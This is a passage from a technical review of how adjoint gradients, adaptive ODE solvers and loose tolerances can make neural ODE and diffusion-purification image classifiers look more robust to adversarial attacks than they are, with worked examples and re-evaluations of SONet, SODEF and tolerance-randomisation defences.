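Suppose the loss equals the network's output, which is −2 for a clean start of 1, and the attacker may move the start by up to 0.1. Using the derivative −2, the attacker lowers the start to 0.9 and raises the loss to −1.8. With the adjoint derivative, which is positive here, a sign-based attack raises the start to 1.1, and the loss falls to −2.2. PGD would repeat this mistake at every iteration and end with an input whose loss is lower than the clean input's.

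In this example, the signs agree once the steps are shorter than 1/3. Ten Euler steps give a derivative of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, while the adjoint still gives 0.050. An error in size alone doesn't harm a sign-based attack on a single number, but a pixel usually affects many entries of the state. Suppose a pixel x sets z₁(0) = x and z₂(0) = −0.04x, z₁ decays as before, z₂ stays constant, and the loss is their sum at time 1. With ten Euler steps, the derivative with respect to x is 0.028 − 0.040 = −0.012. The accurate adjoint gives 0.050 − 0.040 = +0.010, which has the wrong sign for the ten-step model.

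The single-step network also breaks the non-crossing property, since starts of 0.5 and 1 end at −1 and −2, in reversed order. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found the same behaviour in trained models. On a synthetic task, a model trained with steps of 1/256 had smooth trajectories that did not cross, while trajectories crossed in one trained with steps of 1/8. They also trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Euler's method and RK4, then tested them with other step lengths and solvers. Switching to a more accurate solver left test accuracy unchanged if the training steps were short enough, but reduced it sharply if they were too long. A model trained with steps that are too long works only with the solver it was trained with, so an accurate adjoint solve differentiates a function that classifies images badly.

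Some trained models pass this test. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network with ACA and a low-order adaptive solver, then tested it on CIFAR-10 with six solvers, including Euler's method and RK4. Its error rate stayed between 4.85% and 5.52%. An attacker can switch solvers with little compute to check whether the adjoint gradient is plausible, but stable accuracy on clean images does not prove that the two gradients agree.

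### Sources of error

The adjoint method reconstructs the forward state by running the ODE backwards, which can fail even when the forward solve is easy. In the network above, one Euler step forward takes 1 to −2, and one step back gives −8 instead of 1. Ten Euler steps each way recover 0.39. With ten steps each way, the second-order midpoint method recovers 1.02 and RK4 recovers 1.0001. The error matters whenever f is nonlinear, because the backward solve then evaluates the Jacobian at the wrong state.

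Strong damping makes the reconstruction harder, since dynamics that shrink differences forwards magnify them backwards. This is a problem for robustness research because layers built to damp perturbations have states that are hard to recover. For dz/dt = −100z, Gholami and colleagues needed about 200,000 time steps to recover the starting value to within 1%. For dz/dt = −10,000z, they could not do it in double precision. When they ran an MNIST image through a residual block with a single random convolution and then solved backwards, the reconstructed image looked nothing like the original, and an adaptive solver did not help.

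The forward and adjoint solves use different time points, which causes a further error even when the forward states are known exactly. Consider dz/dt = −z² with z(0) = 1 and one Euler step of length 1, which ends at 0. The derivative of that step is 1 − 2z(0) = −1. An Euler step on the adjoint equation starts at time 1 and uses the Jacobian there, which is 0, so it gives +1. Gholami and colleagues compare this to replacing a layer's input with its output during backpropagation. They say the error is proportional to the step length, so shorter steps reduce it, although their paper elsewhere associates the problem with small steps. An adaptive solver chooses new steps for the backward solve, and their number and positions generally differ from those of the forward solve.

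The tolerance on the adjoint solve matters more to an attacker than to a developer training a model. As noted earlier, Dopri5 divides its estimated error by atol plus rtol times the size of the entry. If the classifier is so confident that the entries of the adjoint a are about 0.0001, and atol is 0.001, an error as large as a itself counts as only 0.1. This is well below the limit of 1, so the solver never shortens a step to make the gradient accurate. Sign-based attacks discard the gradient's size but keep these errors. A simple remedy is to multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward solve.

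A tighter tolerance requires more computation. Kidger, Chen and Lyons (2020), in *Hey, that's not an ODE*, trained a related model on recordings of spoken words. When they made both tolerances a hundred times tighter, the backward solves used 78.0 million evaluations of f over training instead of 14.4 million, and test accuracy hardly changed (92.4% against 92.6%). Leaving the weight gradients out of the error estimate cut the backward evaluations by 40% to 62% in this experiment. The weight gradients never feed back into z or a, but including them in the estimate can make the solver reject steps that are accurate enough for the rest of the state. An attacker who uses a library's default adjoint function may therefore spend extra computation on steps rejected because of weight gradients the attack doesn't need.

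Step sizes that depend on the input add a term to the derivative that the adjoint method ignores. In the earlier example, dz/dt = −3z with z(0) = 1, two Euler steps of length 0.25 and 0.75 multiply z(0) by (1 − 0.75)(1 − 2.25) = −0.31, so the derivative with fixed steps is −0.31. If the solver instead lengthens the first step by 0.1 for every unit increase in z(0), and shortens the second to match, the change in step lengths adds 0.45 and the true derivative becomes +0.14. ACA treats the accepted step lengths as constants, so it would still return −0.31. The missing term is small when the tolerance is tight, because the output then barely depends on the step lengths, but with a loose tolerance it can be large enough to change the derivative's sign.

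Full backpropagation through an adaptive solver differentiates through rejected steps as well as accepted ones. Each attempted step takes its length from the previous attempt, and Zhuang and colleagues point out that differentiating the whole chain makes the computation much deeper, so gradients can vanish or explode. Discarding the rejected attempts avoids this but also discards the dependence of the step length on the image. With either method, the attacker misses the jump in the output that occurs when a small change in the image turns an accepted step into a rejected one, because the derivative on either side doesn't reflect the jump. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the apparent robustness of their own stabilised network to adaptive step sizes.

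### Measured errors

Few measurements of the gradient error have been published. Zhuang and colleagues used the equation dz/dt = kz with the loss z(T)², whose gradient with respect to z(0) is 2z(0)·e^(2kT). They computed this gradient with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.00001 for a range of end times T. ACA came closer to the formula than the adjoint method or backpropagation through all attempted solver steps. But the formula gives the gradient of the exact solution, and an attacker needs the gradient of the network as the solver runs it.

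Training results give indirect evidence. Zhuang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with ODE blocks on CIFAR-10 and reported error rates of 9.8% with the adjoint method, 9.3% with backpropagation through all attempted solver steps, and about 5% with ACA. The training setups also differed, as ACA used another solver and full backpropagation used smaller batches to save memory. Gholami and colleagues also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 reached lower accuracy with the adjoint method than with the gradient of the solver's steps, and that training with the adjoint method and an adaptive solver diverged in the first epoch.

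A bad gradient in training usually lowers the accuracy that a developer reports, but in an attack it raises the robust accuracy, so the developer has less reason to notice it. Both methods remain in use. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) presents them as alternatives for training, with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1 during training and 0.001 during validation.

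### Attacks with both gradients on a neural ODE classifier

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) evaluates SODEF, a Lyapunov-based neural ODE classifier from Kang and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives the robust accuracy.

| Model and gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Underlying classifier without SODEF | 53.69 |
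| SODEF, adjoint method | 57.76 |
| SODEF, backpropagation through the solver | 49.28 |

SODEF seems to raise the underlying classifier's robust accuracy by about four points when the attack uses adjoint gradients, but lowers it by more than four points when the attack uses gradients through the solver. The choice of gradient therefore reverses the conclusion about whether the ODE layer helps. The 49.28% measured with gradients through the solver is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

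The adjoint figure for SODEF may be a previously reported one, as it is for another defence in the same table. If so, the attacks being compared may differ in other settings too. A single model also cannot show how large the gap usually is.

Lee and Kim say that the original evaluation of SODEF used the adjoint method. If Kang and colleagues attacked their baselines the same way, their re-tests may have overstated the robustness of the plain neural ODE and TisODE. The re-tests would still be evidence against the claim of intrinsic robustness, because most of the two models' scores under PGD and AutoAttack were already close to zero.

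### Diffusion-based purification

Much more evidence comes from diffusion purification, a defence that puts a solver in front of an ordinary classifier. It adds noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step) to remove that noise and, ideally, the adversarial perturbation with it, and then classifies the result. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, which removes the noise by solving a stochastic differential equation. An attacker must differentiate through that solve, as with a neural ODE, and also average over the random noise.

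Memory is an obstacle to computing these gradients. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking five denoising steps takes up to 25 GB for a 2 GB diffusion model working on images of 256 by 256 pixels. To limit memory use, the evaluation of DiffPure used the adjoint method, whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps. The DiffPure paper tested the method on a simple equation with a known gradient and found close agreement when the solver's steps were small.

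Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with one from a surrogate process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps so that backpropagation fits in memory. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD with averaging over the noise was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. The surrogate made the attack much stronger even though its gradient only approximates that of the full defence. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the whole defence where possible, and otherwise using the surrogate rather than the adjoint method.

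Later work mostly confirmed the lower figure. *DiffAttack* (2023) backpropagates through the purifier segment by segment to save memory. *ADBM* (2024) describes the adjoint attack on DiffPure as flawed but also criticises its replacements. It argues that the surrogate does not give the full gradient and that an earlier checkpointing attack used too few iterations or noise samples. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that put DiffPure at 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's result.

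The warning has since become common in the purification literature. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that the adjoint method is exact in theory but depends on the solver in practice, and uses the surrogate instead. *NADD* (2026) says that adjoint gradients are inexact and can lead to overstated robust accuracy.

*TARO* (2026) extends the point to purifiers that clean an image by running an optimisation on it. Each optimisation step uses a gradient that depends on the image. An attack that treats this gradient as a constant omits a second-derivative term, and *TARO* argues that it is no longer a true white-box attack. Holding an adaptive solver's step lengths constant is a similar shortcut, because in the deployed model they also depend on the image.

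## Does the apparent robustness come from adaptive step sizes and loose error tolerances?

Huang and colleagues trained a neural ODE classifier only on clean images, yet it withstood PGD better than an adversarially trained network. Most of that robustness disappeared when they changed the solver and the attack. They blame the adaptive solver, whose step lengths vary with the image and so make the attacker's gradients misleading. Their results are strong evidence that PGD had bad gradients, but weaker evidence that the step lengths were the cause. Another group recommended loose error tolerances as a defence, but this works only against an attacker who uses a different tolerance.

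### The stabilised block

The block has two states, x and z, and each drives the other:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

W is a learned weight matrix (a convolution in most of the blocks), Wᵀ is its transpose, σ is the activation function and γ is a small damping factor. The block's input sets x at time 0, and the block returns z at time T. Since z can have a different size from x, the block can change the dimension of the data, which an ordinary neural ODE cannot do. It also needs half the weights of a residual block because both equations share W.

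The minus sign in the second equation provides the stability. If we drop σ and γ and let x, z and W be single numbers, the equations become dz/dt = wx and dx/dt = −wz, which rotate the point (x, z) around the origin. Rotation preserves distances, so two points that start 0.1 apart stay 0.1 apart. The equations also preserve distances in higher dimensions, because their combined matrix is skew-symmetric (its transpose equals its negative).

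Huang and colleagues used the block in two networks. SONet (stabilised neural ODE network) has five of these blocks to extract features, followed by a pooling layer and a sixth block that produces the class scores. SOBlock is a ten-layer residual network, ResNet10, with one stabilised block in place of its first convolution.

### The stability theorem

The theorem requires a strictly increasing σ and a small positive γ. Under these conditions, for any distance δ there is a radius such that two inputs within that radius of each other give outputs within δ of each other, however long the block runs. The proof has four steps:

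1. Stack the two states into y = (x, z). The equations become dy/dt = σ((A − γI)y), where A is skew-symmetric.
2. Differentiate. The Jacobian is D(A − γI), where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, all positive.
3. This Jacobian has the same eigenvalues as D^½AD^½ − γD. The first term is skew-symmetric and the second is negative on the whole diagonal, so every eigenvalue has a negative real part.
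4. Conclude that the system is stable and that the length of y never exceeds its starting value.

The bound in the fourth step does not follow from the third. For example, all the theorem's conditions hold when W = 1, γ = 0.01 and the activation is a leaky ReLU that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. If x and z both start at 1, then at time 1 they are about 0.98 and 1.98, so the length of y has grown from 1.4 to 2.2. If x starts at 1.1 instead, the gap between the two trajectories grows from 0.10 to 0.14. This example shows that the block can enlarge a perturbation, but it does not refute the theorem, which guarantees only that some safe radius exists.

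The experiments also depart from the theorem. Huang and colleagues set γ to 0 in all their stabilised blocks, so the real parts of the eigenvalues are zero and the third step fails. In the slides of a talk on the work, *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) show a group normalisation layer inside each feature block. This layer rescales the state and is not in the theorem's equations. The proof uses the ℓ2 norm, and they note that it carries over to other norms only up to a constant that depends on the input dimension.

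### PGD scores after training on clean images

Huang and colleagues trained both networks on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs without adversarial examples, using the Dopri5 solver with a tolerance of 0.1. They compared the two with a ResNet10 trained with TRADES at a weight of 6. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 64-channel versions, with perturbations limited to 0.031 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

| Model | Clean | PGD²⁰, ℓ∞ | PGD¹⁰⁰⁰, ℓ∞ | PGD¹⁰⁰⁰, ℓ2 |
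|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 39.79 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 57.37 |
| ResNet10 with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 56.87 |

SOBlock beats the adversarially trained network in every column, with clean accuracy 15 points higher. But SONet's accuracy drops 37 points when PGD takes 1,000 steps instead of 20, while the TRADES network's drops half a point. PGD was therefore still far from its best result on SONet after 20 steps, and the table doesn't show that 1,000 steps were enough.

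It is also odd that SOBlock does better than SONet. After its first block, SOBlock is an ordinary residual network trained on clean images, and such networks usually have almost no robustness under PGD. In the linear case the theory is built on, the first block preserves the length of a perturbation, so the rest of the network receives it at full size. Stability in the first block therefore cannot easily explain SOBlock's 62% accuracy. Huang and colleagues called the result surprising and then varied the solver.

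### The solver comparison

For these experiments, they put the stabilised block in a larger network, the 34-layer WRN-34-10, and trained it with five different solvers. Euler's method and RK4 took a single step of length 1, while Bosh3 (third-order), adaptive Heun (second-order) and Dopri5 used adaptive step sizes. They ran the same test on ODENet, their name for a neural ODE without the stabilised design. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

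| Model | Solver and tolerance | PGD²⁰ | PGD¹⁰⁰⁰ | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler | 0 | 0 | 94.41 |
| SOBlock | RK4 | 0 | 0 | 92.06 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, 0.1 | 71.20 | 63.20 | 94.22 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, 0.01 | 64.66 | 46.40 | 93.98 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, 0.001 | 63.87 | 46.20 | 94.32 |
| SOBlock | Bosh3, 0.1 | 66.00 | 52.84 | 92.85 |
| SOBlock | Bosh3, 0.01 | 67.06 | 59.74 | 92.30 |
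| SOBlock | Bosh3, 0.001 | 65.03 | 55.31 | 92.38 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun, 0.1 | 61.16 | 55.84 | 92.42 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun, 0.01 | 63.95 | 53.79 | 92.43 |
| SOBlock | Adaptive Heun, 0.001 | 57.68 | 45.33 | 92.73 |
| ODENet | Euler | 0 | 0 | 87.04 |
| ODENet | RK4 | 0 | 0 | 87.78 |
| ODENet | Dopri5, 0.1 | 42.69 | 13.14 | 87.41 |
| ODENet | Dopri5, 0.01 | 37.20 | 8.36 | 87.46 |
| ODENet | Dopri5, 0.001 | 36.19 | 7.75 | 87.54 |

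Robust accuracy is zero with both fixed-step solvers, with or without the stabilised design, and above zero with every adaptive solver. The theorem does not explain this difference, because it applies to the differential equation regardless of which solver approximates it. Low order does not explain the zero for RK4 either, because RK4 is a fourth-order method.

### CW and SPSA

Huang and colleagues then applied the CW and SPSA attacks, at the same ℓ∞ limit, to the original ResNet10-based models, which used Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1. CW ran for at most 100 iterations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

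| Model | Channels | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 32 | 0 | 2.50 |
| SOBlock | 32 | 0 | 7.64 |
| ResNet10 with TRADES | 32 | 38.92 | 63.60 |
| SONet | 64 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 64 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet10 with TRADES | 64 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The SPSA scores are the clearest evidence that PGD had bad gradients on SOBlock. SPSA is a much weaker attack than PGD²⁰ on the 64-channel TRADES network, where it leaves 65.97% accuracy against PGD²⁰'s 45.24%, but a much stronger one on SOBlock, where it leaves 11.68% against 62.35%. SPSA uses only the model's outputs, so it should not beat an attack that follows useful gradients. The SPSA run was short, and a longer one might have lowered the SOBlock score further.

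These results refute the claim that the stabilised models resist white-box attacks better than adversarially trained ones. De Marinis and colleagues nevertheless summarise SONet as a provably stable architecture with non-trivial robustness after training without adversarial examples. This matches the opening of the SONet abstract, but the abstract later reports the failure against CW and SPSA.

### How input-dependent steps mislead PGD

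Each PGD iteration changes the image, which can also change the solver's steps. Huang and colleagues recorded these steps for ODENet. At a tolerance of 0.1, Dopri5 covered the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps, and the boundary between them moved from 0.262 after one PGD iteration to 0.253 after 100 and 0.244 after 1,000. In their slides, they describe the changing steps as confounding the gradients for PGD.

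The equation dz/dt = −3z illustrates the size of the effect. Dopri5 multiplies the starting value by 0.083 when the step boundary is at 0.262 and by 0.091 when it is at 0.244, while the exact factor is 0.050. From a start of 1, the shift in the boundary alone raises the output by 0.008. If the attacker moves the start from 1 to 1.03 and the steps stay the same, the output rises by only 0.0025. A gradient that treats the steps as fixed captures only this smaller change.

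The effect of the solver's step choices on the output shrinks quickly as the tolerance tightens. At a tolerance of 0.001, the solver took three steps after one PGD iteration, with boundaries at 0.097 and 0.423. After 1,000 iterations it took four, with boundaries at 0.094, 0.409 and 0.981. On the same equation, the two step sequences give outputs that differ by 0.0003.

### Tests of this explanation

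Loose tolerances explain part of the robust accuracy of SOBlock with Dopri5, but they cannot account for its whole lead over the fixed-step models, which score 0%. If changing step lengths were the main cause, a tight tolerance should remove most of the robust accuracy. Under PGD¹⁰⁰⁰, accuracy drops from 63.20% to 46.40% as the tolerance goes from 0.1 to 0.01, but only to 46.20% at 0.001. That is still above the 44.70% of the smaller network trained with TRADES.

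The other adaptive solvers show no steady trend. Bosh3's robust accuracy is 52.84%, 59.74% and 55.31% as the tolerance tightens. Huang and colleagues suggest that an overly loose tolerance in a low-order solver makes training inaccurate, which lowers robust accuracy. But Bosh3's clean accuracy is highest at the loosest tolerance.

Each row of the solver comparison is a separately trained network, so the weights change along with the solver. Training with an adaptive solver may produce weights that are harder for PGD to attack, whatever solver the attacker uses. The fixed-step models took a single step, while the recorded runs of Dopri5 took at least two and evaluated f at least six times per step. The comparison has no fixed-step solver with several short steps, which would separate the effect of adaptivity from that of accuracy. Yan and colleagues used ten fixed Euler steps, so adaptive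 steps cannot have caused their neural ODE's lead over the CNN.

The attacks also differ in their loss function. PGD used cross-entropy, while CW and SPSA used the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score. Huang and colleagues say CW's gradients are robust because of this loss. But CW also differentiates through the adaptive solver, and it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so the gradients through the solver were good enough for an attack that used the margin loss.

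One possible explanation is that an adaptive adjoint solve can be inaccurate when the gradient is tiny, as the cross-entropy gradient is for a very confident classifier. The margin loss avoids this problem, as does a fixed-step solver, which does not use a tolerance. This would fit the results for both losses and the partial effect of tighter tolerances, but only if the attack used the adjoint method. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 before the backward solve would test this explanation.

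A better experiment would train one network and keep its weights frozen:

1. Train SOBlock with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.001, then replace the solver with RK4 and many short steps. Check that clean accuracy does not change.
2. Run PGD on the fixed-step version and backpropagate through its steps.
3. Classify the resulting images with the original adaptive version.
4. Repeat the attack with the margin loss, then with weights trained using a fixed-step solver.

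If the fixed-step version falls to 0% and its adversarial images also fool the adaptive version, the adaptive solver was masking the gradient. If the fixed-step version still scores about 46%, the cause is in the weights or the loss, and the fourth step would show which.

### Loose tolerance as a defence

In *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers* (2019), Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues saw the link between tolerance and robust accuracy as an opportunity. They trained networks with Dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.001 and changed the tolerance only at test time. This keeps the weights fixed, which avoids one of the problems with the SONet comparison. Their ODE-only network passes the image through one convolution, an ODE block and a linear layer. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD, using the same tolerance for the attack and the test.

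In *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2021) attacked the same architecture with the ℓ2 version of CW, again at matching tolerances. The table combines both sets of CIFAR-10 results. The attack columns give the attack's success rate, as a percentage of correctly classified images, so lower is better for the defender.

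| Model and tolerance | Clean error | PGD, ℓ∞ 0.01 | PGD, ℓ∞ 0.03 | PGD, ℓ∞ 0.05 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 7.3 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ODE-only, 0.0001 | 9.1 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ODE-only, 0.001 | 9.2 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ODE-only, 0.01 | 9.3 | 50 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| ODE-only, 0.1 | 10.6 | 35 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| ODE-only, 1 | 11.3 | 28 | 81 | 97 | 100 |

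Loosening the solver's error tolerance from 0.0001 to 1 cut the success rate of PGD at radius 0.01 from 73% to 28% and raised the clean error by 2.2 percentage points. However, each PGD step in that experiment was as long as the allowed radius, so the attack could not refine its perturbation. At radius 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255, the attack still succeeded on 81% of images at the loosest tolerance. A second network, with two residual blocks before the ODE block, was only slightly more robust than the residual network at the training tolerance. The attack at radius 0.01 succeeded on 79% of images for this network and 81% for the residual network.

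Carrara and colleagues suggested that a loose solver blurs the decision boundaries and weakens the perturbation inside the ODE block. They found that the clean and attacked trajectories were closer together at looser tolerances. However, they generated each attack at the same tolerance they used for the measurement. A looser tolerance could also bring the trajectories closer together by making the attack's gradient less accurate and its perturbation less harmful.

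CW succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image at every tolerance, but it needed larger perturbations when the solver was loose. The reported average perturbation rose from 0.000024 at a tolerance of 0.001 to 0.000137 at a tolerance of 1. If these are mean squared changes per pixel value, as their size suggests, they correspond to ℓ2 norms of about 0.27 and 0.65. On MNIST, the success rate fell from 99.7% at a tolerance of 0.0001 to 69.7% at 1. This version of CW doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it could in principle turn any digit into another. Its failures on MNIST therefore mean that the optimiser got stuck within its 100 iterations, which suggests bad gradients.

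### Attackers who know the tolerance

The 2021 paper also proposed detecting attacks by classifying each image 20 times, each time with a random tolerance between 0.00001 and 0.1, and rejecting the image if too few of the answers agree. When all 20 had to agree, the method kept 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed 15% of the adversarial ones. The attacker had the weights and used the training tolerance of 0.001, but did not know about the random tolerances.

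Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, let the attacker choose a tolerance too. They crafted CW images at each of five tolerances from 0.0001 to 1 and tested them at all five. The defence did best on CIFAR-10 when images crafted at 0.001 were tested at 1 (66.2% of attacks failed), and on MNIST when images crafted at 1 were tested at 0.001 (78.3% failed). Attacks always succeeded when the two tolerances matched, because the experiment excluded images on which the attack had failed at its own tolerance. This excluded no CIFAR-10 images, since CW had succeeded on all of them.

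Small mismatches between the attack and test tolerances protect much less. On CIFAR-10, images crafted at a tolerance of 0.0001 still fooled the network as intended in 92.1% of cases at a test tolerance of 0.001. Large mismatches help partly because CW looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that a small numerical change in the output can push it back. An attacker can counter this by raising CW's confidence parameter, which makes the attack seek a more confident error.

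The obvious attack on random tolerances would average the gradient over many of them, as Athalye and colleagues did for other randomised defences. Carrara and colleagues expected such an attack to need a large budget and planned to devise one, but their 2022 experiments tested only attacks crafted at a single tolerance. The reported detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the defence. De Marinis and colleagues, describing the 2022 paper, note that the attacker typically uses the training tolerance. A white-box attacker has no reason to do so. Carrara and Falchi (2022) applied the same tuning to networks that distinguish original from altered images, and reported encouraging results in *Tuning neural ODE networks to increase adversarial robustness in image forensics*.

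### Later work on solvers

*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* makes a different argument for adaptive solvers, that methods such as Dopri5 bound the error adversarial noise causes because they shorten their steps until they meet the tolerance. But the tolerance limits only the estimated numerical error for one starting state. An attacker exploits the distance between the exact solutions from two different starting states, which the tolerance does not limit.

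Solver choice also affects measured robustness when step sizes are not adaptive. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) compared fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods that use four evaluations per step on MNIST. Methods with different coefficients gave different robust accuracies, and robust accuracy also varied with step size. Because the attacks, FGSM and PGD, rely on gradients, these differences could reflect either the models' real robustness or the quality of the gradients.

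*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) tested an attack that tries to change the solver's sequence of step lengths and ignores the label. On MNIST at a perturbation of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of images after standard training and 99.3% after adversarial training. Even after training for provable robustness, it succeeded on at least 65%. This confirms that adversarial perturbations change the steps, as Huang and colleagues had observed for PGD, but a new sequence of steps does not necessarily change the prediction. *AntiNODE* uses the same weakness to slow the classifier down, by crafting images that make an adaptive solver do more work.

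Recent work on the dynamics of neural ODEs can overlook the effect of the solver. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) measures vulnerability by how much the neural ODE stretches a tiny disturbance between time 0 and time T. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the largest stretching factor, divided by T, and the training method keeps it small. For the exact solution of dz/dt = −3z, the exponent is −3, so disturbances shrink quickly. A network that solves this equation with a single Euler step from time 0 to time 1 doubles every disturbance, so its exponent is +0.69.

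## Do Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points protect a classifier?

Kang and colleagues wanted the ODE layer to remove perturbations, which TisODE's steady-state loss does not ensure. In their model, SODEF, they trained the layer so that the features of clean images lie near equilibrium points that attract nearby features. A perturbed feature should then drift back toward the equilibrium point before the final layer classifies it. On CIFAR-10, adding this layer to an adversarially trained network seemed to raise its accuracy under AutoAttack by about four percentage points. In re-tests with stronger attacks, the layer gave no gain and probably did some harm.

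### Stability near an equilibrium

Let z* be an equilibrium, so that f(z*) = 0, and write a nearby state as z* + u. To first order in u,

du/dt = J·u

where J is the Jacobian of f at z*. Each eigenvalue λ of J contributes a component that changes over time like e^(λt), so every small disturbance dies out if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The Hartman–Grobman theorem extends this to the nonlinear equation. If no eigenvalue has a zero real part, the trajectories in some neighbourhood of z* behave like those of the linear equation, up to a continuous change of coordinates.

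The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood. The equation dz/dt = z² − z has a stable equilibrium at 0, where the derivative of f is −1. A solution that starts at 0.9 returns to 0, though slowly (0.77 at T = 1 and 0.06 at T = 5), while one that starts at 1.1 grows without limit. Negative eigenvalues also do not rule out temporary growth. If J has the rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), both eigenvalues are −1, but a disturbance of 0.1 in the second coordinate causes a disturbance of 0.37 in the first by time 1.

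Computing the eigenvalues of a large Jacobian during training takes a lot of computation, so SODEF uses a condition that takes less. A matrix is strictly diagonally dominant if, in each row, the absolute value of the diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Every eigenvalue of a matrix lies within that sum of the diagonal entry for at least one row. If a row has −3 on the diagonal and the absolute values of its other entries add up to 2, any eigenvalue within that distance has a real part of at most −1. All eigenvalues of a strictly diagonally dominant matrix with a negative diagonal therefore have negative real parts. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) fails it even though both its eigenvalues are −1. If the condition holds at every state, the largest coordinate of the gap between two trajectories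 also can't grow, even temporarily.

### The penalties and the fixed output layer

SODEF passes the image through a feature extractor, an ODE layer whose f has two fully connected layers, and a linear output layer. Besides the classification loss, training minimises three penalties at the feature z(0) of each training image:

α₁·‖f(z(0))‖ + α₂·exp( Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ ) + α₃·exp( Σᵢ ( −|Jᵢᵢ| + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Jᵢⱼ| ) )

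J is now the Jacobian at z(0), and the three penalties have weights 1, 0.05 and 0.05. The first pushes the feature towards an equilibrium, the second pushes the diagonal entries of J below zero, and the third pushes J towards diagonal dominance. The exponentials stop the last two penalties from dominating the loss once their conditions are met.

Each exponential penalty sums over all the rows, so a good row can offset a bad one. If J is diagonal with entries −5 and 1, the exponentials are only 0.018 and 0.002, yet disturbances grow along the second coordinate. In the trained network that Kang and colleagues examined, however, all the eigenvalues at the starting states had negative real parts.

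The output layer has fixed weights. If equilibria of different classes lay close together, each would have only a small safe neighbourhood, so Kang and colleagues chose class vectors that point as far apart as possible. Among k unit vectors, the largest cosine between any two cannot be below −1/(k − 1), because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. For ten classes, the smallest angle between any two vectors is therefore at most about 96°, slightly more than the 90° between orthogonal vectors.

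This layer accounts for much of the measured gain. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, Kang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the feature extractor and a linear f, which they could make stable by construction. The table gives percentage accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 0.1 on their scale.

| ODE block | Output layer | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Trainable | 2.6 |
| None | Fixed, maximally separated | 20.5 |
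| Linear, no stability constraint | Fixed, maximally separated | 18.8 |
| Linear, stable | Trainable | 5.6 |
| Linear, stable | Random orthogonal | 24.7 |
| Linear, stable | Fixed, maximally separated | 29.2 |

The fixed output layer adds 17.9 points without any ODE block. The stable block adds another 8.7 points, but only 3.0 when the output layer is trainable.

### Why not every feature can be a stable equilibrium

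Ideally, every clean feature would be a stable equilibrium. Kang and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3 that this is impossible if the features fill some open region of feature space with positive density. If f is continuous and zero at almost every feature in the region, it is zero throughout the region, because a nonzero value at one point would imply nonzero values in a small ball around it. The Jacobian there is zero too, so no eigenvalue has a negative real part, and the equilibria cannot attract neighbouring points because those points are also equilibria.

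They therefore require only a small average ‖f(z(0))‖ and at least one stable equilibrium per class. To prove that such dynamics exist, they set f(z) = −β(z − c) on the set of features of each class, where c is that class's equilibrium and β is small enough to keep ‖f‖ within its limit. But a small β damps perturbations only weakly. If features lie up to 10 units from c and ‖f‖ may not exceed 0.1, β is at most 0.01, and a perturbation shrinks by only 5% by T = 5. The first penalty thus slows the convergence that is supposed to protect the classifier.

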